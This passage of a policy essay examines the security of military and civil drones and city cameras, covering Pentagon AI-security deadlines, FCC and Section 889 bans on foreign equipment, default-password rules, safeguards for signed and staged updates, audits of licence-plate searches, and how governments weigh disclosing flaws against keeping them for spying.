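| 1512 | Adopt a security policy for AI, then report on how well its practices work | 16 June 2026 for the policy, 31 August 2026 for the report |
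| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI contractors and put it into its purchasing rules | 16 June 2026 for a progress update, none for the framework |

The law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it met the deadlines. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a related public instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and each project must record which models it used.

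Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins". On 30 September Hegseth set up a programme to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare, and its new purchasing process emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Speed can improve security when the enemy changes its methods every month. But an office judged on how many drones it delivers may cut the tests that delay them.

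Congress may add reporting duties. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act contains a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions that would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The act was not final in October 2026.

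### Bans by maker and country

The United States relies heavily on country of origin to regulate civil cameras and drones. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying cameras made by Hikvision and Dahua, along with equipment from three other Chinese companies. Agencies also can't sign contracts with firms that depend on such equipment. The section doesn't stop businesses without federal contracts or funding from buying it.

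The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) goes further, because most devices that contain a radio need its authorisation before anyone can sell them in the United States. It refuses new authorisations for equipment on its Covered List, and in December 2025 it added every foreign-made drone and important foreign components to that list. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components* (2026) says the components include flight controllers and communications systems, and that the government feared surveillance, data theft and destructive operations. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, the list also has categories for routers, power inverters and advanced robots, but only the drone category names components.

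Drones already in use can keep flying, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Carves Out Blue UAS and 'Buy American' Drones* (2026) notes. In January 2026 the FCC also exempted two groups of new drones from its Covered List. Holland & Knight's *FCC Exempts Certain Drones from Covered List* (2026) says the exemptions end on 1 January 2027 unless the government extends them.

One exempt group is drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon started the list in 2020 to identify models that meet strict security criteria, after Congress had forbidden it to use certain foreign drones. The other group is drones that count as American under federal purchasing rules, which currently require more than 65% of the cost of a product's parts to be domestic. That test doesn't measure security, so an American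 drone that obeys commands from anyone could pass it.

### What a ban can and can't prevent

A maker that works for a hostile government can do things that outside hackers usually can't. It holds the key that signs updates, so a malicious update would pass every automatic check. It can also behave normally for years and attack at the start of a war, so inspecting the product beforehand offers limited protection. Governments can also compel unwilling makers to help them. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so the government may know how to break into a drone before its foreign owners can patch it.

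The public record seems to contain no proven case of a Chinese drone or camera maker sabotaging foreign customers on its government's orders. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government would save such an attack for a crisis.

A ban on hostile suppliers does not stop attackers from breaking into loyal ones, such as Germany's Quantum Systems, Australia's CubePilot, and the American companies Flock and Verkada.

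The benefit of banning Chinese drones depends on how well the replacement maker protects itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a police force with Chinese drones faces a 2% chance each year that the Chinese government exploits them and a 1% chance that someone else breaks into the maker, for a total risk of about 3%. Under a ban, the force switches to a small domestic maker, which brings the risk from the Chinese government close to zero. If outsiders have a 2% chance of breaking into the new maker, the ban cuts the total risk by a third. If the new maker has no security staff and the chance is 4%, the ban makes the force less safe.

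Bans on foreign drones are most convincing for armies, ministries and power grids, where a hostile state has most to gain and could time an attack to do the most damage. The case is weaker for a farmer who photographs his fields. Banning drones from every foreign country is harder to justify on security grounds, because it treats a Danish drone like a Chinese one. It also leaves buyers with fewer models, so more drones will share each flaw.

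Lists of approved drones are better targeted than rules based only on country of origin, because someone also examines the drone itself. But every software update changes the product, so an approval should lapse unless the maker also shows how it protects its signing keys and its update server.

### Default passwords

Since 29 April 2024, the United Kingdom has barred makers from selling internet-connected consumer products that share a factory password, wherever the products are made. Each device must have its own password or one the owner chooses. Makers must also tell people how to report flaws and how long they will provide security updates. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

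A random password of eight lower-case letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so a short list of factory logins like Mirai's would almost never contain it.

The rule doesn't cover cameras sold earlier, which may stay in use for ten years, or equipment sold only to professionals. It also would not have protected the Flock cameras that 404 Media found, which anyone could access without a password. Rules for police and city systems should therefore also require operators to check regularly, from outside their own networks, which of their cameras strangers can reach.

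### Updates and partial grounding

A ban or a password rule would not have stopped the false QBase update. An army can require two signatures on every update, one from the maker and one from its own technicians. If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of obtaining each key in a given year, the chance of obtaining both that year is 0.04%. The second signature helps only if the technicians examine the update before signing. They could at least phone the maker to confirm that it meant to release the update, which would have exposed an unscheduled one like that at Quantum Systems.

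Updates can also go out in stages. An army with 500 drones might install a new version on 10, fly them for a week, move on to 100 more and then update the rest. A faulty or crudely sabotaged update would then disable 10 aircraft at most. A careful attacker could still get past the trial by setting the malware to activate on a later date. Staging also delays urgent changes, such as a new way around enemy jamming. Commanders need the power to skip the stages, and the army should record who does so.

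To ground only part of a fleet, an army has to know which software version each aircraft and ground station runs, and which of them connected to the suspect server. It could also keep a third of its ground stations off the network and update them later by hand. Those stations would lack the latest fixes for a while, but their drones could probably keep flying during an investigation.

It is safer for crews on the ground to decide whether to launch than to create a remote command that grounds the whole fleet, because an intruder could use that command himself. If an army wants to recall aircraft already in the air, it should keep the recall command on a separate computer with its own key.

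### Flight without satellites

Buyers can require suppliers to show how a drone performs when it loses satellite navigation. A contract might require a ten-minute flight under jamming and set a maximum position error at the end. A second test could feed the drone a false position that drifts by a metre a second and measure how long it takes to detect the error. Both tests would cost much less than a fleet that cannot navigate in wartime, but they need a closed range and official permission because the jamming and false signals would also affect other receivers.

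A civil drone may not need to finish its mission during a cyber-attack, but it needs a safe way to stop. Landing immediately isn't always safe, for example when a delivery drone is above a busy road. Regulators could require makers to state what a drone will do if it is attacked, and could let cities rule out routes where that would be dangerous.

### City cameras

Two-step login should be required for anyone who can search a shared police database. Some of Flock's police customers declined it while it was optional, and one careless department can expose everyone's data. The FBI has required two-step login for access to its criminal-justice information since October 2024, and states could apply the same rule to license-plate searches. Each officer also needs a personal account, because officers who share logins would get around the rule.

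Some places already limit storage by law. New Hampshire requires police to delete number-plate scans within three minutes unless the plate is on an alert list. A hacker who broke into the system would find almost no scans, but police also can't look up where most cars were last week. A limit of a few days would keep much of that ability, because detectives often search soon after a crime. Cities should base the limit on their own records of how old scans were when they proved useful.

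Audits work better when they look for patterns than when they check searches at random. A Florida officer looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times. If his department made 100,000 searches in that period, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a 30% chance of seeing one of his, and it might look routine. A program that counted how often each officer searched for each plate would have put him near the top of its list. Someone outside the department should run the program, since colleagues may be reluctant to act on the result.

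### A duty to report

According to Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, Quantum Systems says it reported the attack to the competent authorities, but doesn't say which law, if any, required this. Since EU law exempts purely military products, defence ministries should require such reports in their contracts. A confidential warning within 24 hours would match the rule for civil products and keep the details from the enemy.

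The warning must also reach other customers. Spain and the Netherlands buy from the same company, so their armed forces would need to hear of a poisoned update as quickly as Germany's. A 2015 law that gave American companies some legal protection for sharing such warnings expired on 30 January 2026. In April, Congress was considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

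### Governments that exploit the flaws they should fix

Governments that must defend cameras and drones also break into them. Israel's cyber directorate helped a farmer secure the camera above his chickens, while Israeli intelligence was reportedly watching Tehran through its traffic cameras. If an agency finds a flaw in a camera used by both its own country's cities and an enemy, reporting it to the manufacturer protects the cities but ends the spying once the enemy installs the patch.

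The United States decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for spying, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. The rules favour disclosure unless there is a clear reason to keep the flaw secret, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept. Britain published a similar process in 2018.

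The strongest argument for keeping some flaws secret is that intelligence from them can save lives, and that an enemy will not disclose its own in return. But someone else may find the same flaw or steal it. The American National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years. Its exploit leaked in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. Criminals and states then used it against unpatched computers, including some in British hospitals. The malware delivered by the false Ukrainian accounting update of June 2017 also used the exploit to spread.

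The decision therefore depends heavily on how long a flaw stays secret. In 2017 RAND researchers estimated from a private collection of exploits that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Another 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Over five years, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw is about 25% at RAND's rate and 56% at 15% a year. Both estimates predate AI agents that can search code for flaws, so the true rates are probably higher now. That strengthens the case for disclosing flaws and for reviewing those kept secret more than once a year.

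Outsiders can't judge how well the American process works. The government told Congress that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it doesn't say how many it kept secret. Its rules also allow exceptions, for example when an agency has promised a foreign partner or a seller to keep a flaw secret. An agency that buys its exploits can therefore avoid the review by signing such a promise. Congress could require agencies to publish annual totals of flaws kept and bought, from which an enemy could learn little about any one flaw.

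This conflict does not arise for many cameras, because spies can log in with a factory password and do not need a secret flaw. The American process excludes badly configured devices. A government can warn its citizens to change their passwords without telling the enemy anything new, and it loses access only if the enemy also follows the advice. Tehran's cameras stayed open to intruders for years after Iranian exile groups publicly showed that they were vulnerable.
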